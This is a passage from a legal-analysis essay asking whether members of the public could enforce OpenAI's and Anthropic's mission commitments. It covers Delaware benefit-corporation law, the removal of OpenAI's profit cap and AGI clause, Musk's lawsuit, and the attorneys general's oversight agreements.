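But the Foundation keeps its veto only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. In September 2026 every Foundation director except one, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If the company wanted to change its mission, the Foundation's consent would come mostly from the people who had proposed the change. OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm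 that the Foundation's powers would survive the sale.

### Is a certificate a contract for the public's benefit?

Delaware courts often describe a company's certificate as a contract among its shareholders. A claimant could therefore argue that humanity is an intended beneficiary, just as Marion Seaver was, because the shareholders agreed that the company "will promote" a benefit for all of humanity. She could also cite OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes a PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission".

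Delaware's PBC statute is a serious obstacle to public rights under these agreements. Under section 365, the public benefit provisions do not give a director "any duty to any person on account of any interest" that person has in the public benefit, or on account of any interest the company's conduct materially affects. A woman who loses her job to an OpenAI model may be someone whose interests the directors must balance, but they do not owe that duty to her. For most practical purposes, the statute has the same effect as a clause denying rights to third parties, and it applies whether or not the shareholders included one.

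The claimant could reply that section 365 protects only directors, whereas she is suing the company for breaking its own promise. She has a point on the wording, but section 367 also limits who may bring any kind of action to enforce the balancing requirement. In an unlisted company, claimants must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's 26 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $130 billion, so 2 per cent was worth about $10 billion.

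For a listed company, the threshold for suing is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Selling shares to the public would therefore make it far easier for a group of sympathetic investors to sue, but they would still be suing as shareholders.

A Delaware court would probably follow *Astra* and refuse to let a contract claim get around the statute. It would be strange if anyone who claimed to be a beneficiary could enforce the balance when shareholders with $5 billion of stock could not. The claim would also be hard to win under the third part of California's test, because people who set up a PBC can reasonably expect the statute to leave enforcement to shareholders.

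A shareholder with less than 2 per cent has a slightly better argument under the safety clause. Because the clause tells directors to consider only the mission, she might say that she is not asking a court to enforce any balance. OpenAI could answer that the certificate presents the safety rule as the result of balancing. Even if her argument succeeded, it would help small shareholders, not the public.

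Shareholders with enough stock to sue would also face obstacles. Section 365 treats a director's balancing decision as sound if the director was informed and had no personal interest in it, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's certificate also protects directors from paying damages for failing to strike a proper balance, unless they had a conflict of interest.

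Even if a court were to recognise the public as a beneficiary, the right could still be changed, because a Delaware company can amend its certificate. By default, the board proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Until 2020, a public benefit corporation needed two-thirds of the votes to give up its public benefit, but now the default rule applies to that change too.

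OpenAI's certificate specifically provides for amendments to the article on public benefit, because it makes them subject to the Foundation's approval. Without that provision, the public might have argued, in a state with immediate vesting, that a general power to amend was not specific enough. Whoever the article's beneficiary is, its drafters expected that it might change and decided who would have to consent.

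A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. Elon Musk set up his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. The company did not announce the change at the time, and the public had no vote on it.

### The safety committee's contract

Another OpenAI agreement fits the pattern of *Seaver v. Ransom* better than any certificate. The California Attorney General's memorandum required a contract between the company and the Foundation giving the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The company is the promisor and the Foundation is the promisee. The Foundation is a charity, and the memorandum describes its directors as owing duties to its "public beneficiaries", so the Foundation presumably wanted the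 promise for the public's benefit.

A claimant could argue that she needs a right to sue because the Foundation may not enforce the contract. The Foundation's directors would have to act against a company that almost all of them also help to run. This argument is stronger than any based on the certificate, and section 365 does not obviously defeat it, because the company's duty comes from a separate contract.

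A member of the public who sued would have to show that the company and the Foundation meant to benefit her in a way that justified a lawsuit. A court would probably find that they chose a committee to make difficult safety decisions and did not want the public to relitigate them. The attorney general can also step in if the Foundation neglects its duties.

The contract's exact wording could settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it. It may expressly deny rights to outsiders. The attorney general is entitled to a copy and to prompt copies of any material amendments, but the memorandum does not require his consent to them. Unless the contract has a special amendment clause or someone has a vested right under it, the company and the Foundation could change it by agreement, though the Foundation's directors would have to respect their duties as directors of a charity.

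### Anthropic's certificate and trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC. Its 2026 certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Unlike OpenAI's certificate, it does not name any type of decision in which the mission must come first, so the directors balance the public benefit against other interests as they see fit. Sections 365 and 367 restrict the public's claims in the same way at both companies.

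Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and serving trustees now choose new ones after consulting the company. The Trust holds special shares that pay no dividends but let it elect a majority of the board. As of April 2026, it had appointed four of the seven directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries in the ordinary sense, though its name suggests that humanity is one. It is a noncharitable purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim, so it lacks the beneficiaries who could normally take trustees to court. Because it isn't a charity, attorneys general don't supervise it as they do charitable trusts. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who advised on the Trust, wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement could be enforced by Anthropic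 itself and by groups of stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough, but they did not mention the public.

The Trust also has less control over Anthropic's mission than the Foundation has over OpenAI's. It cannot veto changes to the public benefit. According to Fried and Reiter, it is entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, but not of a change to the public benefit. The Trust's main protection is its majority on the board, because an amendment to the certificate ordinarily has to start there and the four directors could refuse to propose one.

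But they might not be able to do much on their own. For matters listed in an investors' rights agreement, the board may need the support of either a director chosen by certain investors or at least 61 per cent of all directors, and four out of seven is only 57 per cent. The agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know which matters it lists or whether it denies rights to third parties.

The trust agreement isn't public either, but Anthropic's advisers have described how investors can change it. A large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and assume that investors could use it to remove the trustees and the directors they appointed. The required majority rises over time, but Anthropic has not disclosed the threshold.

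In contract terms, this is a reserved power, and the investors have had it from the start. Anyone who relies on the Trust relies on an arrangement the investors can change, so even having their rights vest immediately would not help.

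## Has the public relied or assented so as to block changes already made?

Even if a court held that humanity was an intended beneficiary of OpenAI's agreements, which seems unlikely, section 311 would have let OpenAI and its investors change the promise until someone who had not yet heard of the change relied on the promise with good reason, sued on it, or accepted it at a party's request. OpenAI and its partners have since removed two terms that critics regarded as protection for the public, one that limited investors' profits and one that kept Microsoft from getting AGI.

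### The profit cap

OpenAI (2019) announced the cap in March 2019, together with its new for-profit company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to the cap, and the nonprofit would own anything above it. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI planned to negotiate later caps with each investor and expected the multiple to fall.

"The cap" was therefore a set of privately agreed caps. In *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al.*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) set out Microsoft's main investments and their caps. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for rights to as much as $20 billion in profits. In March 2021 it invested another $2 billion, on which it could redeem up to $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a cap of $60 billion that would rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025.

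The multiple fell from twenty to six, but the annual increases raised the ceiling. If they compounded, the $60 billion ceiling would double about every four years and reach roughly $370 billion after ten increases. An OpenAI representative testified that the 2019 company's overall cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual profits only after that.

In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would remove the cap. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes him as saying that it made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". That October, OpenAI gave everyone ordinary shares, whose value is not capped. The nonprofit received its 26 per cent stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit's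 board approved the terms unanimously. *Not For Private Gain* criticises OpenAI for not disclosing the size of the warrant or the details of the old caps. It also warns that rewarding the nonprofit for a tenfold rise could tempt it to favour speed over caution.

A simplified example gives a rough idea of what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose the investors' ceilings totalled $250 billion and never rose, and the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors had collected all of it. Suppose too that nobody dilutes the nonprofit's 26 per cent. The example leaves out the warrant.

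| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off with shares if OpenAI does only moderately well, but it loses heavily if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders said AGI might make it. The warrant narrows the gap, though probably not by much. The Information, which Obsolete cites, reported that the warrant could bring the nonprofit hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. Rising ceilings would also have narrowed the gap. If they had grown to $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing in the third row.

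Obsolete also considers a much larger outcome, in which OpenAI might be worth $30.9 trillion, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI. The old ceilings would have limited Microsoft to less than 1 per cent of that, whereas a 27 per cent stake would be worth more than $8 trillion.

Critics call the change a taking, but humanity was already entitled to future profits only if its right to them had vested. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that humanity is giving up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars "it was already entitled to". OpenAI, however, expected to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029, so it did not yet owe the nonprofit anything above the ceilings.

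### The AGI clause

Microsoft's first investment came with a collaboration agreement, which both the nonprofit and the for-profit company signed. Microsoft would build a supercomputer and become their exclusive cloud supplier. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. The partnership covered only technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license even that technology if licensing it would harm the mission.

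OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would decide this too early. Altman presented the exclusion as a safeguard for the public. In Senate testimony from May 2023, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2025), he listed it among the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission and said AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

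OpenAI and Microsoft weakened their AGI clause in stages, which *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces through announcements and press reports. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the previous year's agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's Charter still defined AGI by the work it could do.

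Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer cut off Microsoft's access. It would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies removed that effect too, so the payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was defunct.

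The public has a weaker claim to the AGI clause than to the cap, because the cap sent money to a charity, while the clause only limited what Microsoft could use. To uphold the public's claim, a court would have to read that limit as a promise to keep AGI for everybody's benefit. Altman's testimony somewhat supports that reading, but he was describing the nonprofit's powers, and the nonprofit might have used them to give Microsoft a licence anyway.

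In 2019, 2021 and 2023, OpenAI also assured Microsoft in writing that their agreements would not put OpenAI in breach of any obligation to a third party. If the public had a vested right at the time, the assurances were wrong and Microsoft might have had a complaint against OpenAI, but the public would have kept its right. The assurances are also not good evidence that no such right existed, because a company that thinks it can change a promise freely will not regard the change as a breach. Gonzalez Rogers considered them when Microsoft argued that it had not known of any duties to Musk, and found that they contradicted Musk's account but did not defeat it.

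### Who changed position?

Anyone claiming to have relied on the profit cap must have acted after March 2019 and before learning of its removal. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, but nobody could reasonably have relied on the cap after Altman's announcement in May 2025.

Most of Musk's donations came before there was any cap to rely on. He gave about $38 million in total, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. He paid for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, so some of that money came after the announcement, but he had agreed to continue donating in February 2018, when he left the board. He may have relied on a different promise, which he says OpenAI made to him as a donor, that it would remain a nonprofit.

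The nonprofit itself did much more in reliance on the new structure. In 2019 it moved substantially all its intellectual property and all its employees into the for-profit company. Courts are also generous to charities when they need to show reliance, as Abely (2022) explains in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*. A section of the Second Restatement makes a pledge to a charity binding without proof that the charity relied on it. Only New Jersey and Iowa seem to have adopted that rule without qualification, but courts have often accepted minimal or even fictitious reliance. The nonprofit could show actual reliance, but its own board approved the removal of the cap, and a beneficiary cannot block a change it has agreed to.

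Among individuals, OpenAI's employees have the best evidence of reliance. In April 2025, twelve former employees tried to file a brief in Musk's case, arguing that the nonprofit structure had helped with recruitment and that many people had joined because of it, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, called the Charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. The court refused to accept the brief, according to the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*.

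Turning down another job to join OpenAI would be a material change of position, even if the OpenAI job paid well. But these employees cared mainly about nonprofit control, which OpenAI kept in a weaker form. The cap limited their returns, so its removal may have made them richer. Markov told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Employees had also signed agreements with OpenAI about their stakes, so they were hardly outsiders to the arrangement.

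Users have a weaker case. A subscriber may have chosen ChatGPT over a rival because she liked the idea that surplus profits would go to humanity. But she still received the service she paid for, and a court would probably not treat a monthly subscription as a material change of position.

Lawmakers might have relied on the profit cap by choosing not to legislate. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that "profit for investors and employees is capped by binding legal commitments" and that the nonprofit kept the rest for humanity. A senator who believed this might have seen less need to tax the gains from AGI. But nobody can show what Congress would otherwise have done, and it can still pass such a tax. The IRS cannot have relied on the cap when OpenAI applied for its tax exemption in 2016, because the cap did not yet exist.

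Even people who did change position would have to show that their reliance was justified. In 2019 OpenAI's lasting commitment was to its mission. It hoped that the structure would last until the mission was complete, but warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The caps on investors' profits were also negotiable and largely secret. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post correcting the common belief that every investor had the same cap, noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged the 20 per cent annual increase, which the press had reported in 2023.

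Altman's testimony was firmer than the 2019 announcement, and a listener could reasonably have taken "binding legal commitments" to mean that the cap was permanent. But the phrase was also accurate in a narrower sense, since a contract binds the parties until they agree to change it. Altman did not tell the senators that OpenAI and its investors had given up the power to change the cap.

The notice requirement helps the public more when the parties keep a change secret. Suppose a scientist took a job at OpenAI in early 2024 because she knew that Microsoft had no rights to AGI and assumed that the Charter's definition applied. The companies had already adopted the $100 billion test, but the press did not report it until that December. If she was an intended beneficiary and her reliance was justified, the new definition would not bind her, even though the companies adopted it before she relied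 on the old one.

### Did anybody ask the public to accept?

OpenAI announced the cap on its website and Altman described it to senators, but there is no sign that OpenAI or an investor asked for the public's assent, as section 311 requires. Employees did sign agreements at OpenAI's request, accepting that the Charter came before their own financial stake, but that is not the same as accepting a gift on humanity's behalf.

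Altman came closest to inviting the public's assent in 2018, when he said OpenAI had published its Charter "so the public would hold us accountable". A claimant could argue that anyone who took him at his word had assented. But he was inviting scrutiny of the Charter, and OpenAI introduced the profit cap only the following year.

The English rule would be easier to satisfy, because assent counts there even if nobody asked for it. A woman in Leeds could have written to OpenAI in 2019 to say that she accepted its promise. But the Act protects the entitlement of the person who assents, and she had no authority to accept for anyone else. If everybody had to write separately, OpenAI would have needed the consent of each person who wrote, which could have been several billion people but more likely a few hundred.

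In 2025 OpenAI negotiated the removal of the cap with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who represent the public. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met twenty conditions. Because they enforce the nonprofit's charitable duties, a court would probably give their decision considerable weight. Strictly speaking, though, they could not waive a contract right that belonged to members of the public.

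### Could one lawsuit protect everyone?

Musk sued in August 2024, nine months before Altman announced the end of the cap. The timing would have satisfied section 311, but Musk sued over promises he said OpenAI had made to him, not as a beneficiary of the investors' agreement. He later dropped a claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract with him.

If a member of the public had sued on the investors' promise in time, the court could not have kept the profit cap for that person and removed it for everyone else. Section 311 does not address this problem. In the old New York streetcar cases, a passenger could sue over her own fare without protecting everyone else's, but the profit cap cannot be divided that way. If the nonprofit should have received $750 billion, an equal split among eight billion people would come to about $94 each, and a court could not enforce the cap for only one person's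 $94.

The court could let her protect the cap for everyone, which would give one stranger a veto over the restructuring. It could award her $94 and let the change stand, but that would do almost nothing for the public. Or it could let her bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many.

Retirees have used class actions in this way. They resemble the public because an employer and a union negotiate their benefits and may later want to cut them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Glass* (1971), usually called *Allied Chemical*, the company and the union had agreed on a workers' health insurance plan in 1950. Retired workers could join by paying premiums out of their pensions. After Congress created Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, the union wanted to renegotiate the retirees' benefits. The company thought Medicare had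 made the plan useless and offered retirees something in exchange for leaving it.

The Court held that the company had not committed an unfair labour practice, even if its offer changed the plan before the agreement ended. Retirees were neither employees nor members of the group that the union represented, so the company had no duty to bargain about them. At a U.S. congressional hearing later that decade, a supporter of a bill to reverse the decision complained that unions and employers could now alter retirees' terms unilaterally.

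That complaint concerned labour law's duty to bargain, and retirees could still sue under the contract itself. In a 1997 case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a class of hourly workers who had retired from Masonite between 1973 and 1993 argued that their health benefits had vested for life. An employer can also bring the suit, as in *John Morrell and Co. v. United Food and Commercial Workers*, where the company sued the union and a retiree who represented the others. The union had signed a letter preserving its position that the company could not change current retirees' health benefits without its consent. No one is known to have put a similar reservation into OpenAI's agreements on the public's behalf.

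The public is also much harder to treat as a class than a company's retirees. Pittsburgh Plate Glass knew who its retirees were and could make each of them an offer. The retirees wanted broadly the same thing, whereas members of the public have conflicting financial interests in the cap. Millions of people own Microsoft shares through their pensions, and some would lose money if a court restored the cap. A court would hesitate to let one person represent both them and people who own no shares.

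Even retirees do not get the benefit of the doubt about how long a promise lasts. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states used to presume that employers and unions meant retirees' health benefits to continue for life. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption in *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Tackett* (2015). According to Justia's summary, the justices objected to "placing a thumb on the scale" for retirees. Courts should not read ambiguous wording as a lifetime promise, and obligations under a labour agreement ordinarily end when the agreement does.

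*Tackett* was about benefits after an agreement had expired, whereas OpenAI and its investors replaced an agreement that was still in force. But the court's reasoning in *Tackett* makes it harder to argue that the cap was permanent simply because OpenAI had set no end date. A 1972 appeal, *George E. Jackson v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.*, is closer to OpenAI's situation. The court said the parties could alter a pension plan before employees' rights vested, and none of the plaintiffs had yet qualified for retirement. The nonprofit was in a similar position while OpenAI's profits were still below the ceilings.

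### The volunteer's lost year

The best claimant would be someone who gave something up for OpenAI without working there. An example would be a security researcher who heard Altman's testimony in May 2023, turned down a paid job at a rival and spent a year testing OpenAI's models without pay because she believed that the largest profits from AGI would go to humanity. OpenAI would have welcomed her help and known why she was giving it.

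She has a serious argument for vesting. She materially changed her position two years before OpenAI announced the end of the cap. She relied on its chief executive's testimony to Congress, which he gave when he wanted lawmakers to trust the company. She couldn't read the investors' agreement, so it would be harsh to blame her for not knowing whether the parties could amend it. Section 311 does not limit a beneficiary to what she lost, so she could ask a court to protect the whole cap even though she gave up only a year's salary.

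A research institute that relied on a promised grant would be protecting its own money, but she would be using her lost salary to control the profits of a company in which thousands of other people had invested, some of whom had relied on the opposite outcome. Obsolete reported that investors might be able to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, and the Japanese investor SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the plan went ahead. The nonprofit, which would have received the money above the cap, had also accepted shares instead. A judge who restored the cap at her request would overrule the charity that was supposed to spend that money for her benefit.

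The case against her is stronger. Section 311 suits cases where the person who relied on a promise is also the person who would benefit from it, and it gives a court little reason to let one volunteer decide for everyone. If OpenAI had misled her, a sympathetic judge could compensate her for the lost year and leave the new shares as they are.

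## What have courts and attorneys general done about OpenAI's founding promises?

Elon Musk, a donor, brought the lawsuit that came closest to testing OpenAI's founding promises. He sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in August 2024, saying they had taken his money to build a nonprofit and then turned it into a business. Microsoft became a defendant too. Musk's complaint made more than two dozen claims, so the case shows fairly well which legal theories a judge will take seriously.

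### An agreement made of emails

Musk has called the founders' promises the "Founding Agreement", but both sides accepted that no single document contained a contract. He argued that his emails with various defendants between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract, one the parties have stated in words. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, rejected this argument in a single sentence and did not let him try again.

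She gave no reasons, but the emails suggest some. In September 2017 Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". He expressed a feeling but did not say how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or what Musk had to do in return.

The judge did let Musk's claim of an implied contract go forward. People can make a contract through their conduct, and Musk said he had given his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. At that stage, the judge had to assume that his allegations were true. In an earlier ruling, she had called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises.

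But she also made Musk choose between overlapping claims. In October 2025 he dropped the implied contract claim and kept one for unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has kept a benefit he should in fairness give back. As a result, no court has decided whether the contract existed or what its terms were. Dropping the contract claim also ended Musk's claim that Microsoft had interfered with the contract.

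None of the claims in the judge's orders was a third-party beneficiary claim. Musk did not need one, because he said OpenAI had made its promises to him. If he was right, OpenAI was the promisor, he was the promisee, and humanity was the third party that stood to benefit. A member of the public could have argued that she was an intended beneficiary of Musk's contract with OpenAI, but she would first have had to prove that the contract existed.

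Even then, Musk and OpenAI could have cancelled the promise under section 311 before her right vested. If OpenAI had offered Musk $1 billion in early 2025 to settle and release it from any duty to remain a nonprofit, humanity's protection would have depended on whether Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, wanted the nonprofit more than the money.

Two of Musk's other claims failed for reasons that matter to the public. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf as its members. The judge held that they lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Musk also accused OpenAI of false advertising, partly because it had announced in December 2015 that it would benefit humanity without needing to make a profit. He lost because he hadn't relied on the announcement. By his own account he had agreed to fund OpenAI six months earlier,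 and he had helped write the announcement. Someone who donated after reading it would not have had that problem.

### Can a donor enforce a charity's promises?

Musk got furthest with a claim from charity law. A charitable trust can arise when someone gives property intending the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. Musk said his donations of about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office space, had created such a trust, and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming, in effect, a closed-source business run for profit. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* let the claim go to trial.

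OpenAI argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust. In California, only the attorney general could enforce one until *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). In that case, some trustees of a college founded to teach osteopathic medicine sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit. It found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power" and let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust sue to enforce it.

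The court in *Holt* also wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation". Gonzalez Rogers reads the court as mainly concerned about lawsuits by the general public. Trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity, so letting them sue was a much smaller risk. In *Moch*, Cardozo had worried about how much a company might have to pay the public. *Holt* raised a different problem, because a charity could spend years in court even if nobody suing it wanted money.

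Musk was no longer a trustee or director at OpenAI, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers followed the Third Restatement of Trusts, which since 2012 has allowed donors to enforce charitable trusts. The Second Restatement had expressly barred them from doing so. In 2005, a California appeal court had let a donor sue UCLA's foundation, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to appoint anyone suitable.

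OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not paid it directly. His money had gone through an intermediary charity and through donor-advised funds, which legally own a donor's money once he pays it in and usually follow his advice about where to send it. The judge thought it was enough that Musk had advised the funds to give the money to OpenAI and they had done so. Otherwise, she reasoned, many charitable gifts would become harder to enforce.

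That left the question of whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. OpenAI said Musk had simply supported its work. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial. She added that a condition could count even if it matched what the charity was already doing.

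The evidence included Brockman's private notes from November 2017. After he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes mattered mainly to Musk's separate fraud claim, which the judge also allowed to continue.

In 2024, the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser commented on an earlier version of Musk's suit and called him "surely the wrong person to bring it". In her view, donors give up the power to sue along with the money, unless the gift document says otherwise. She also warned that a competitor could use this kind of lawsuit to take value away from a charity, an obvious worry when the donor owns a rival company. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling gives donors more power to sue than that, but it does not help people who gave OpenAI no money. They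 are part of the general public, whose lawsuits worried the court in *Holt*.

### Too late

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims the same day, May 18 (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). His claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties failed for the same reason (SFist, 2026).

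California allows three years for a fraud claim and two for the kind of unjust enrichment claim that Musk brought. Both periods start when the claimant discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk publicly complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He maintained that he discovered the true extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

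The jurors ruled on timing and never reached Musk's allegations, The Decoder (2026) reported. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether he had attached terms to them, or whether OpenAI broke those terms. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and called the result "a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

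An appeal would probably focus on the judge's findings rather than the jury's verdict. Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would review Gonzalez Rogers's own finding about when Musk should have known, and appeal courts generally overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong.

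If Musk wins in the end, the public might benefit even though it had no right in the case. He had asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman to leave its board. Giving the damages to the charity is normal in charity law, where someone who successfully enforces a charity's purpose doesn't keep the money.

Time limits would also be a problem for other private claimants, because OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit company in 2019. California's attorney general has longer, because section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives him ten years to sue over charitable property.

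### Two officials for "all of humanity"

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. After both pressed OpenAI, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan.

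Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That is an unusual client for an official elected by one state's voters. The beneficiaries cannot instruct Jennings or replace her with another lawyer, and most of them cannot vote in Delaware or California, the two states whose attorneys general reviewed the deal.

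But a representative of this kind avoids most of the problems that a member of the public would have under contract law. Jennings didn't have to show that humanity was a narrow enough class, or that anyone had relied on OpenAI's promises or accepted them. She could start negotiating as soon as she heard about the plan.

As a result of the negotiations, the company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the research, technology and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end this arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

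### Veto, representative or watcher?

The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI gives the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries" no way to enforce the fiduciary duties that its directors owe them.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
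- a change to the company's certificate that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

If the Foundation decides to give up its right to choose the company's directors, it must send Bonta all the material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count. He can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense, but he has no power under the memorandum to refuse it. Unless he negotiates a change or persuades a court to step in, the Foundation can go ahead after 21 days.

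The notice rules are looser for changes to the authority of the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model. The Foundation must tell the attorney general about material changes in advance, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

A member of the public would probably have trouble enforcing the memorandum itself. Bonta signed it "on behalf of the People of the State of California", so the People are in a sense already a party, with the attorney general acting for them. An individual Californian who sued as an intended beneficiary would face the usual presumption against such claims under government contracts. OpenAI could also point to a clause that applies the terms "only to the Parties". That clause appears under a heading about other cases and was probably meant mainly to keep the memorandum from affecting other lawsuits, but its wording would still weaken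 her claim. Someone who lived outside California would have an even weaker one.

The memorandum can end only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing, so OpenAI can't leave on its own when the terms become inconvenient. But a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from every promise in it without anyone else's consent. In contract terms this is a reserved power, so the two parties would probably keep it even if a member of the public had relied on the memorandum.

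The public therefore has no veto. The memorandum mostly lets the attorney general monitor the company through notices, regular meetings and the company's yearly public report. He also represents the public, but that role comes from charity law, which made him responsible for supervising charitable assets long before OpenAI existed. The memorandum reserves all his rights, so he can still go to court, but it doesn't oblige him to.

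California's attorney general also represents the state's other interests. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits to the state, and it treats moving the headquarters as seriously as changing the mission. Someone representing only humanity might not care where the headquarters was, though keeping it in California makes OpenAI easier for the state to supervise.

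Critics thought the attorneys general had settled for too little. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. Blue Cross of California was a precedent. The nonprofit health insurer moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, coalition member Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the same people could run both the nonprofit and the company. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence.

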